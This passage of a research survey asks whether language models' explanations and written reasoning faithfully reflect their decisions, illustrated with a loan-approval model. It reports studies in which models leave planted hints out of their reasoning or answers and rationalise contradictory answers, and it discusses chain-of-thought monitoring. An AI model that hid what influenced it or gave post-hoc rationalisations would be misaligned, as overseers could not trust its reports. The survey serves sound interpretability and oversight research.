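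Karvonen and colleagues asked five models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The two Qwen models' explanations did not improve the predictions.

The choice of cases probably explains much of the disagreement with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for surprising behaviour, where the obvious explanation is most likely to be wrong. A routine loan application is more like the cases in which explanations helped. But people are most likely to ask for an explanation when a decision surprises them, and Karvonen and colleagues' less favourable result may be more relevant to those decisions.

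### Asking a model what would change its answer

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested what they call self-generated counterfactual explanations, in which a model describes how a case would have had to differ for its decision to change. For example, an explanation to a rejected loan applicant might read, "I would have approved the loan if your debt had been below 35% of your income."

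The researchers gave seven models three simple tasks. One was to use a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The others were to predict a person's income from age and education, and heart disease from four facts about a patient. Each dataset contained every combination of the permitted values, fewer than 2,000 cases in all, so they could run a model on every case and map exactly where its answer changed.

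The researchers then showed each model a case with the model's own answer and asked it to alter the case so that it would have given the opposite answer. An alteration is valid if the model gives the opposite answer when it sees the altered case in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller alteration would have worked. To measure an alteration's size, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaged the results.

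When the models were free to make any alteration, almost all their alterations were valid but few were minimal. OpenAI's o3 always produced a valid one, but on the three tasks its changes exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance. To make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, 46% of the time. This alteration is uninformative because a house that size is obviously expensive.

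When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid alterations fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found a smallest sufficient change 14.9% of the time, up from 2.9% without the instruction. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues checked several possible reasons for these failures:

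- **Unstable answers.** They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the alterations that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under every wording.
- **Trouble measuring distance.** Some models did struggle to pick the closest of four houses, but o3 was right every time and still could not find its own boundary.
- **No attempt at self-prediction.** In 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never asked what it would itself answer. It wrote as if it were dealing with some other system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid alterations only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

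They suggest that models are bad at this because ordinary training never rewards them for predicting their own answers in another conversation.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* asked ten models, from about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to more than 70 billion, to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own answers would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between success and general ability, but most of their models were already large, so the two results are compatible if size stops helping beyond some point.

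The study measured how much of the original text remained, but not whether a smaller edit would have been enough to change the model's answer. A model can reverse its verdict on a film review by replacing the harsh words with kind ones, even if it can't predict how small a change would reverse it. In another version of the test, models identified the reasons for their original answer before editing the text. This made the explanations look better, because the edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but less accurate, because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

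### Good on average, wrong at the boundary

Explanations can help predict a model's decisions even when the model cannot accurately report where its decisions change, because most predictions do not require knowing that point. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants with clean records if their debt exceeds 42% of their income, but its explanations imply a limit of 36%. If the bank tests the explanations on such applicants, with debts spread evenly between 10% and 60% of income, a reader who relies on them will be wrong only about applicants between 36% and 42%. Those are 12% of the applicants, so the reader will be right 88% of the time.

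Suppose the bank asks how small an increase in debt would have led the model to refuse an approved applicant with a debt of 30%. The model's answer is an increase to just above 36%, but when the bank tries this, the model still approves her. The answer will be wrong in the same way for every approved applicant whose debt is below 36%, because the question always leads to debts just above 36%, the one place where the explanation is wrong.

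A general explanation can also avoid the problem by not mentioning a limit. Told only that the record and the debt both mattered, a predictor can use its own knowledge of lending to guess how much debt is too much. Such an explanation may be useful to somebody reviewing many decisions, but it is much less useful to a refused applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off.

### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

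Training on correct reports made models better at stating their weights, and training may also teach them to say which facts changed their decisions. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

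They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one question, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. Suppose it answers that Jordan wanted to help, but changes its answer to "to take credit" when "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late". An explanation of the second answer gets a reward of 1 if it mentions "secretly" and 0 if it doesn't. If the word had not changed the answer, the explanation would get the reward only if it didn't mention the word. The insertion had changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning the inserted text.

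Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in this way, with either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured success by the correlation between influence and mention. For random words, it rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For hints, they report 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The improvement carried over to kinds of questions the models had not seen in training, with correlations of up to 0.691.

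The figures for hints need some caution. Cheah and colleagues report the same two correlations, to three decimal places, for a second experiment, which suggests a reporting error. In that experiment, they used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models that learned to detect influences this way still failed to mention them when they explained their answers.

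Training on one kind of insertion did little to help with another. After Llama was trained on random words, its mentions of hints had a correlation of 0.178 with the hints' influence. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not help either model with random words.

Even at the higher scores, the model makes many errors. On balanced data, a correlation of 0.536 means the model correctly mentions or omits the insertion at most 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary text, far fewer than half of words change a decision. If one in 20 does and the model is right 77% of the time about each kind of word, then out of 1,000 words it would mention roughly 40 of the 50 that changed the decision and 220 of the 950 that did not. Only about 15% of the words it mentioned would have changed the decision.

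Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations of their behaviour, listing causes and the edits that would demonstrate them. These explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations' specific, confident claims were often wrong.

### Whether training changed the report or the decision

A model's explanations and decisions come from the same network, so training one can alter the other. If a bank trains its model to disclose the influence of postcodes, the explanations might become more accurate, but the model might also start to use postcodes differently.

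Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They labelled insertions as influential or not by testing each model before training, and did not update the labels as the model changed, so a word that originally changed the answer might no longer do so. They warn that the higher scores may partly reflect the models' decisions changing to match the old labels, and they did not measure how much the decisions changed.

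The paper is also unclear about which decisions were used to score the trained models. According to one passage, the evaluation used the trained model's current decisions, but according to another, it used the original model's. If it used the original model's, the experiment shows that a trained model can describe how an earlier version of itself decided. That would be much less useful to a bank, which needs explanations of the model it is using now.

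Outdated labels may do less harm than expected. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour on exam questions that contained hints, and varied the share of training labels that agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% agreed, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, they matched neither well. Cheah and colleagues used a different training method and do not report how many of their labels stayed correct, so that share may have been above or below the level needed.

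Researchers can also try to keep a model's decisions from changing while they train it to predict them. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit would change its behaviour, and in one version they added a penalty for departing from its original responses. With the penalty, the model's ordinary behaviour barely changed, but it predicted the effects of edits no better than it had without the penalty. This suggests that changes in its behaviour during training were not what limited its accuracy.

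### Why accurate prediction does not reveal the mechanism

A system can predict a model's behaviour without any information about how the model works. After training on tens of thousands of examples, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read their conversations. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two models, the other learned to predict that model's behaviour just as well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat explanations as claims about behaviour, not internal computation.

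An explanation can also predict decisions well while naming the wrong cause. Suppose a model decides by postcode but its explanations cite income. Applicants in richer areas tend to have higher incomes, so a reader who relies on income will predict many decisions correctly. Changing only an applicant's income would expose the mistake, but comparing real applicants who differ in both income and postcode would not.

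Better test cases can rule out some mechanisms. If a model refuses every applicant whose debt exceeds half their income, however good their record, the statement "I weigh the debt against the record" will still predict most of its decisions. A tester could show the statement is wrong by taking applicants with perfect records, raising their debt just above the limit, and finding that the model refuses them all.

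One system might add up points for debt and repayment history, while another looks up each combination in a table that stores the same decisions. No test case would show which system was which, because their decisions would always match. The explanation "the record outweighed the debt" would help a reader predict both equally well.

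## Whether a weighing written before the answer produces the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, a sentence such as "the clean record outweighs the debt" becomes part of the text it uses to compute its recommendation. The sentence can then be a step in the decision as well as a description of it.

There are at least three possibilities for the bank's model:

- The text decides the matter. The model had no settled answer before it wrote the sentence, and would have refused the loan if it had written the opposite.
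- The activations favoured approval before the model wrote anything. They produced both the sentence and the approval, and the model would have approved without the sentence.
- The text affects the answer, but so does something it leaves out, such as the applicant's postcode.

A real case may combine these. An early leaning towards approval, for instance, might be weak enough for the text to overturn.

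### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed tests that many later studies have reused. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and it wrote about four sentences of reasoning for each question. They then interfered with the reasoning in four ways:

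1. They cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
2. They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
3. They had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question.
4. They replaced the reasoning with dots.

Rewording barely affected accuracy, so the model's choice of words probably carried no useful hidden information. The dots did not raise accuracy, so the model did not benefit merely from having more tokens to compute with. Where reasoning helped, it seems to have helped through its ordinary meaning.

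The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Models also relied on reasoning less for easier sums, because a model has less need for written reasoning when it can already answer the question.

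The reasoning could also change answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra. So reasoning that doesn't make a model more accurate may still affect its answers. This matters for judgement calls, where there may be no correct answer.

Lanham and colleagues point out that even reasoning written before a decision can be unfaithful. Similarly, the 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, argues that whether the answer depends on the text alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect how the model thought.

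### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Researchers can also look for the answer in a model's activations before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible or whether an action was socially acceptable.

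The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. Using 500 questions of each kind, they subtracted the average of the activations that preceded a "no" from the average of those that preceded a "yes". This gave them a "yes" direction, which they used as a probe, a simple test for information in activations. For 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations pointed in that direction. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

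They also edited the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one test, they replaced it with dots. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Task | Probe's AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by reversing it |
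|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Sports | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

On the anachronism task, the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach their answer, but they usually followed a misleading version of it. The early answer was apparently a leaning that text could override. On logical deduction, the probe was much weaker, yet deleting the reasoning still changed few answers. Perhaps the models worked out the answer while processing the words that replaced the reasoning. If so, a model may be able to answer without its written reasoning even if it had not decided before writing.

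A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Cox and colleagues tested for influence by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated correct facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, which suggests that the activations affected the answer independently of the text.

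This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers also added the direction while the model was writing its final answer, so, as they acknowledge, it may have changed the answer directly. And in a random sample of 200 changed responses, a judging model classed 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, which looks more like damage to the model's reasoning than rationalisation.

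It is also unclear what such a probe detects. Cox and colleagues suggest that theirs picks up general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a specific plan to answer "no". In lending, a probe might pick up "risky borrower" and predict refusals well, even if the model had not yet decided whether to lend. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before a model mentions an option may be detecting that mention rather than the final answer. Even a probe that clearly detects the final answer does not show when the model committed to it.

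Still, several studies from 2026 point to the same conclusion. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) takes as established that activations contain information about the answer before the reasoning starts. It cites work in which researchers predicted, before a model had written anything, whether it would use a software tool, and then reversed that decision by altering activations.

Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, may depend more on what they write. When Cox and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS 20B, their probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and adding the probe's direction to the model's activations hardly changed any answers. They suggest that such models work out most answers in the text, but they tested only one, and their method of altering activations may not suit it.

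A model might also settle on its answer partway through its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts reasoning short at successive steps to find where the model's guess becomes final, and trains probes to recognise that point. A sentence like "on balance, the record outweighs the debt" tends to come near the end of the reasoning, so it could come after that point and have no effect on the answer, even if earlier text did.

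### Planted hints

Even if the written reasoning affects the answer, it may leave out other causes, and cutting or editing it will not reveal them. Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A. They then take the cases where the hint seems to have determined the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Chen, Benton and others ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Cox and colleagues, the models disclosed using the hint in less than 20% of samples. Models without reasoning training seem to do worse. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), they rarely mentioned the hints, while reasoning models mentioned them more often. When a reasoning model mentioned the hint in one response but not in another, the response that left it out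 was shorter in 69% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model. Training that rewards brevity could therefore teach models to leave out what influenced them.

More recent models often acknowledge hints in their reasoning but not in the answer that follows it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports these rates of acknowledgement for three models whose parameters are public:

| Model | In the reasoning | In the answer |
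|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A loan officer who sees only the final answer from such a model would miss an influence that the reasoning disclosed. But these rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Across the whole study, one automated method counted 69.7% of responses as faithful and another counted 82.6%. The methods disagreed mostly about hints that appealed to somebody's opinion or to consistency with earlier answers, which resemble the pressures in an ordinary conversation more than a leaked answer key does.

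Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot include everything that happens in a network, so what it does say can be true even if it leaves out a hint. They found that reasoning that failed a hint test often passed other tests of faithfulness, in some models more than half the time. One of these other tests replaces the reasoning with dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes.

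The two kinds of test measure different things, so their results do not conflict. The text can matter to the answer, as shown when deleting it changes the answer, and still leave out another cause, such as a hint that also changed the answer but is never mentioned.

### Rationalisation without hints

Planted hints are artificial, and models might behave better without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for rationalisation in response to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of factual questions with opposite answers, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model contradicts itself if it gives both questions the same answer.

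The researchers collected ten responses to each question from each model. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model was much less accurate on one version than the other and the errors matched a general tendency to say yes, or to say no, to questions of that type. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These models are now old, but the study shows the problem can arise without a planted hint.

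In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times to the second.

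The researchers acknowledge that changing the order of the names may instead lead a model to recall different facts, so that it reasons honestly from inconsistent memories. This could explain many of the pairs, since models often gave different dates or sizes for the same thing. But for the typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts with a different argument, as in the river example. Probes also found part of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began.

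Contradictions are much easier to spot in geography than in lending, where a model that calls one applicant's debt manageable and another's worrying may be responding to a real difference. A bank could use the reversed-question design by asking the model about the same applicant twice, once whether to approve the loan and once whether to refuse it. If the model usually answers yes to both, the wording is affecting its recommendation, and in at least one version its reasoning supports an answer that the facts about the applicant did not determine.

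### When a model needs the text

Some researchers think reasoning text deserves more trust when a model cannot do the task without it. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Emmons and others (2025) for the argument that, on sufficiently complex tasks, the reasoning is necessary to the decision and therefore useful for monitoring the model.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why most language models have to write out some of their reasoning when a task requires a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last. While a model computes one token, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again. On shorter tasks, models may still write out their reasoning because of what the paper calls a propensity to think out loud. Korbak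 and colleagues consider this a less reliable basis for monitoring than a task that requires written reasoning.

They accept that the argument has limits. A model might use words in a way people cannot interpret, although training on human text makes this unlikely by default. Some of the reasoning could also take place in the activations and not appear in the text.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the argument by giving models clues to maths problems. METR had noticed that the clues in an earlier test by Anthropic were so simple that models could use them without writing out any reasoning. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required a calculation or the solution to a puzzle. It gave three models problems that they could not solve without the clues, and used a prompt designed to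 make them rely on the clues.

METR examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly lacked both the main steps of working out the clue and a statement that the model was using one. But the models often worked through even a complex clue without saying that they were using it. The reasoning was still informative. A second model, which saw the problem and the response but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the responses that relied on clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not.

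This is strong evidence that models write out their reasoning when they need it to reach an answer, but much weaker evidence that the written reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer. A response could count as faithful in METR's test without mentioning where the calculation came from.

### Which side judgement calls fall on

Models can make many ordinary judgement calls without written reasoning. The clearest evidence comes from Cox and colleagues' task on social acceptability. Their models judged actions about as accurately without reasoning as with it, the probe predicted their answers almost perfectly, and deleting the reasoning changed about 1% of the answers. Some of the questions were very easy, such as whether it is appropriate to keep things clean, so results might differ for harder moral questions.

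Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found that how models write out their reasoning can affect their moral judgements. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, either in a free-form response or in four set steps. The steps raised average accuracy from 53.8% to 60.8%, so the instructions must have changed some verdicts. The steps no longer helped when the researchers told the models to use only one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The free-form responses could also contain reasoning, so the experiment does not show how often a model needs to write anything before it judges.

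A simple loan application is probably like the questions about social acceptability. The debt and the repayment record are both on the form, and a capable model may need no intermediate steps to reach a recommendation. A complex application might require the model to work out the applicant's cash flow from years of accounts, but even then the argument from necessity would mainly apply to the calculations. Once the model has written down the totals, it may be able to decide whether the record outweighs the debt without writing more. The reader could then have good reason to trust the arithmetic but much less reason to trust the sentence about weighing.

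Korbak and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will be able to do more complex reasoning in their activations, so fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

### Reversing "outweighs" in the loan explanation

Suppose the bank's model writes, "The debt is high, but the clean repayment record outweighs it", and approves the loan. A tester can edit the sentence to say that the debt outweighs the record, remove any other text that reveals the recommendation, and let the model finish. She should repeat this many times with borderline applicants, and compare the approval rate with the rate after a rewording that keeps the original meaning, such as replacing "outweighs" with "matters more than".

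If most approvals become refusals, the model uses sentences of this kind when they are present. But it may not have needed the original sentence. It might approve as often with no reasoning at all, just as the models usually kept their answers about anachronisms. The model also may not be comparing two quantities. It may treat "outweighs" as the verdict and write the recommendation that matches.

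If the model still approves, the edited sentence did not determine the recommendation. An early leaning towards approval could explain this, but so could the rest of the reasoning, if it still contains praise for the repayment record. The model may also have recognised the edit as a mistake and ignored it. Ignoring it would be sensible for an applicant with very little debt, so borderline cases make a better test.

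The tester can then replace the reasoning with a row of dots. If the approval rate stays the same, the model can reach its recommendations without the text, though it may have used the text when it was there. If the rate changes, the text probably mattered, but the dots may have affected the result themselves because they are unusual in place of reasoning. She could check this by substituting neutral text, such as a summary of the application that does not compare the debt with the record.

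None of these edits would expose a cause that the reasoning leaves out. To find one, the tester has to change the suspected cause, such as the postcode, while keeping the reasoning word for word the same. If the recommendation changes, the postcode affects it without changing the written reasoning. If the recommendation changes only when the model can write new reasoning, the postcode affects it by changing which consideration the model describes as stronger.

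The same test would help with the two loan applications that differed only in the applicant's religion, where Claude Sonnet 4 called the debt insurmountable in one and outweighed in the other. A tester could give both applications the reasoning that ended in approval. If the model then approved both equally often, but still treated them differently when it wrote its own reasoning, the applicant's religion would be affecting the decision by changing what the model wrote about the debt, and calling the debt "outweighed" would have helped cause the approval.

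## Whether anything inside the network corresponds to weighing

Editing a model's written reasoning can show whether the words affect its recommendation, but not how the network gets from an application to an answer. A regression on the model's choices does not show this either, however well it fits.

Suppose a bank's model chooses between two applicants on three yes-or-no facts: whether each has a clean repayment record, a steady job and low debt. One procedure gives these facts weights of 4, 2 and 1 and picks the applicant with the higher total. Another, called a lexicographic rule, checks the facts in that order and picks the applicant who does better on the first one that differs. The two procedures always make the same choice, because each weight is greater than the sum of those after it (4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1).

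One applicant has a clean record, no steady job and high debt. Her rival has a blemished record, a steady job and low debt. With weights of 4 for record, 2 for job and 1 for debt, the weighted sum favours her by 4 to 3, and "her record outweighed his job and his lower debt" describes that calculation well. The lexicographic rule also chooses her, but it stops at the record, so his job and debt play no part. The two procedures agree on every pair of such applicants, so no list of choices could show which one the model used. Nor could a list show the weights, since 100, 10 and 1 give the same choices as 4, 2 and 1.

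Data on how consistently the model chooses can help distinguish a weighted sum from a lexicographic rule. If the model chooses partly at random, a weighted sum should make it less consistent when the totals are 4 and 3 than when they are 7 and 0, whereas a lexicographic rule with occasional slips should be about equally consistent in both cases. But finding that difference would rule out only the lexicographic rule, because a table that stored the right approval rate for every pair of applicants would also produce it.

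The psychologist Paul Hoffman gave a similar warning about human judges in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). He fitted weighted sums to the judgments of people who rated others' intelligence or sociability from sets of scores. For one judge, the predictions correlated at 0.948 with the actual judgments, which was practically perfect after allowing for the judge's own inconsistency. Hoffman argued that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process, because different formulas can predict equally well. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the structure cannot be inferred from a correct formula.

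One psychologist in Hoffman's paper described an elaborate way of judging sociability, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and only when both were extreme. The predictions of a model Hoffman built from this description correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are. By Hoffman's own argument, though, the weighted sum's slightly better fit does not show that the psychologist was wrong about his method.

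Hoffman did not mind this, because he thought that a model of judgment need not resemble anything inside the judge. But the resemblance matters to a loan officer who wants to know whether the bank's model really compared the debt with the record. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. One sentence about a loan is too short to match a network layer by layer, so a fair test should instead check whether the network contains something that corresponds to the debt, something that corresponds to the record, and a step that compares them.

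### Every answer is a sum

In one sense, a language model always adds. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which a layer does not replace a token's list of numbers but computes changes and adds them to the list. The changes come from two kinds of component: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks, which process the list at a single token. The final list x is therefore the sum of the starting list c₀ and the outputs of all the components:

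x = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ

To score a possible next token, the model first normalises x, which means dividing it by a number s that measures its overall size. It then multiplies each entry by a fixed number for that token and adds up the products. If a is the list of fixed numbers for "approve" and r is the list for "refuse", then

score(approve) − score(refuse) = (a − r)·c₀/s + (a − r)·c₁/s + … + (a − r)·cₙ/s

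where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. (In some models, normalisation also subtracts an average or adds constants, but the result is still a sum.) Each term is one component's contribution to the decision. The total is the log-odds of "approve" against "refuse", the same quantity that researchers fit when they estimate decision weights. If three components contributed 2.0, −1.2 and 0.7 and the rest cancelled out, the total would be 1.5, and the model would be about 4.5 times as likely to write "approve" as "refuse".

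The sum treats s as fixed, although s depends on every component. Removing one component would therefore also rescale the contributions of the others. But s is always positive, so it never affects which answer has the higher score.

### Why adding is not yet weighing

This sum cannot show that a model weighed anything, although it resembles the additive model of reasons, with components in place of reasons. It holds for every answer a transformer gives, including when it names the capital of Texas. It would also hold for a transformer that applied the lexicographic rule or had memorised a table of decisions.

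One problem is that components do not match considerations one to one. A single attention head may carry information about both the debt and the repayment record, and hundreds of components may each carry a little information about the debt. A component that contributes 2.0 towards approval need not correspond to any reason a person could name.

Another is that earlier layers can let one fact change the effect of another. Suppose an early layer detects a clean record and stops information about debt from reaching the later layers. The final contributions still add up, but the debt doesn't affect them, so the record has not outweighed the debt. A holist about reasons would say that the record disabled the debt as a reason. A component might also respond only to the combination of a clean record and low debt, and then its contribution could not be divided between the two facts.

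*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that context can change what a part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's network does. When the model completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the activity that represented 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9. But because the prompt also contained a multiplication, the same activity fed into other parts of the network that used the 9 to reach 27.

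A transformer therefore has roughly the structure that Tucker proposes for reasons, in which the context first determines how much each reason weighs and the weights then add up. But the resemblance means little, because a transformer can use this structure to produce almost any pattern of decisions.

### What would show weighing

Better evidence would come from altering activations inside the network. For the loan decision, three findings together would make a strong case that the model weighed the debt against the record:

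1. **Separate representations.** Researchers can alter the activity that represents the debt without altering the activity that represents the record, and the reverse. Each change moves the recommendation in the expected direction.
2. **Graded effects.** Strengthening the representation of the debt little by little steadily lowers the log-odds of approval, and a better record increases how much debt it takes to reverse the decision.
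3. **A meeting point.** Both representations affect the recommendation through a later stage that depends on both. If researchers hold that stage fixed, altering either representation has little effect.

A model that used the lexicographic rule would fail the second test, because strengthening the representation of either applicant's debt would have no effect when their records differed. A model in which a clean record blocked the effect of debt would also fail.

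The third test needs some care, because everything that affects an answer is eventually combined in the final scores. Finding an earlier stage that represented something like the overall case for lending would be more informative. The model could then use the same comparison to answer "approve", answer "yes" or suggest an interest rate.

Researchers should also keep the changes within the range of activity that real applications produce, since a large enough disturbance can change almost any answer. They would have to repeat the tests on many applications. The debt's effect could vary between applications, but holism allows for this, so the variation would not show that the model had failed to weigh the debt.

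### Treating neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) look for reasons directly in a network. They treat each neuron, a unit whose activation is a single number, as a reason for or against propositions such as "this image shows a 3". They run the network on a set of examples and record the neuron's activation on each one. This list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector, and the vector for a group of neurons is the sum of their individual vectors.

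To calculate how strongly a neuron supports a proposition, Hornischer and Leitgeb begin by giving every example a probability, usually the same for all. They multiply each probability by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation on that example, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This makes examples on which the neuron is more active more probable. The strength of the reason depends on how much the odds of the proposition change:

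strength = ½ log( new odds / old odds )

Suppose a neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on two applicants who repaid their loans, and 1 and 0 on two who defaulted. The odds of "this applicant repaid" rise from 1 to (e² + e)/(e + 1), which equals e, or about 2.7. The neuron therefore supports the proposition with a strength of 0.5. A negative strength would mean it counted against the proposition. Although reasons vectors add up, strengths calculated this way generally do not, so a group's support for a proposition can differ from the sum of its members'.

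A neuron's strength depends only on when it is active, and the rest of the network might not use it. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore tested whether altering neurons changed the output. They began with LeNet, a small image classifier they trained to recognise handwritten digits. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, this always stopped the network from recognising the digit. Making the network identify a particular digit that was not there was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for every digit except 3, 4 and 9.

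They then tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on sentences from film reviews, treating each number in a token's list as a neuron. When the model correctly classed a sentence as positive, they took the five numbers in the last layer that counted most strongly for a positive verdict and pushed them far in the opposite direction. They also set the five that counted most strongly against it to their averages. This reversed 97.9% of correct positive verdicts, and a similar change reversed 98.6% of correct negative ones.

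The method evidently finds numbers that matter to the answer. But the last layer feeds directly into the scores, and Hornischer and Leitgeb multiplied activations by five or seven as well as reversing them, so it is not surprising that the verdicts changed. Whether a review is positive is also very close to the verdict itself. To look for weighing, they would need to find separate activity for, say, the good acting and the dull plot in the same review, and test whether one could offset the other. They leave larger models and harder tasks to future work.

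### Moral decisions inside networks

Considerations conflict more clearly in moral dilemmas. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer with only 104,000 parameters on these decisions, and it predicted 77% of the held-out decisions correctly. The model's input lists how many characters of each type, such as doctors, criminals or cats, are on each side.

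The presence of a pregnant woman on one side raised the model's preference for sparing that side by about 12 percentage points, and the presence of a criminal lowered it by about 10. Goel and colleagues call these effects causal, but they are effects of the input on the output, like those of a counterfactual edit, and don't show what happens inside the model. They also report that the model's bias against criminals arises in its first layer and its preference for humans over animals mostly in its second. That finding rests on correlations between the model's attention patterns and its decisions.

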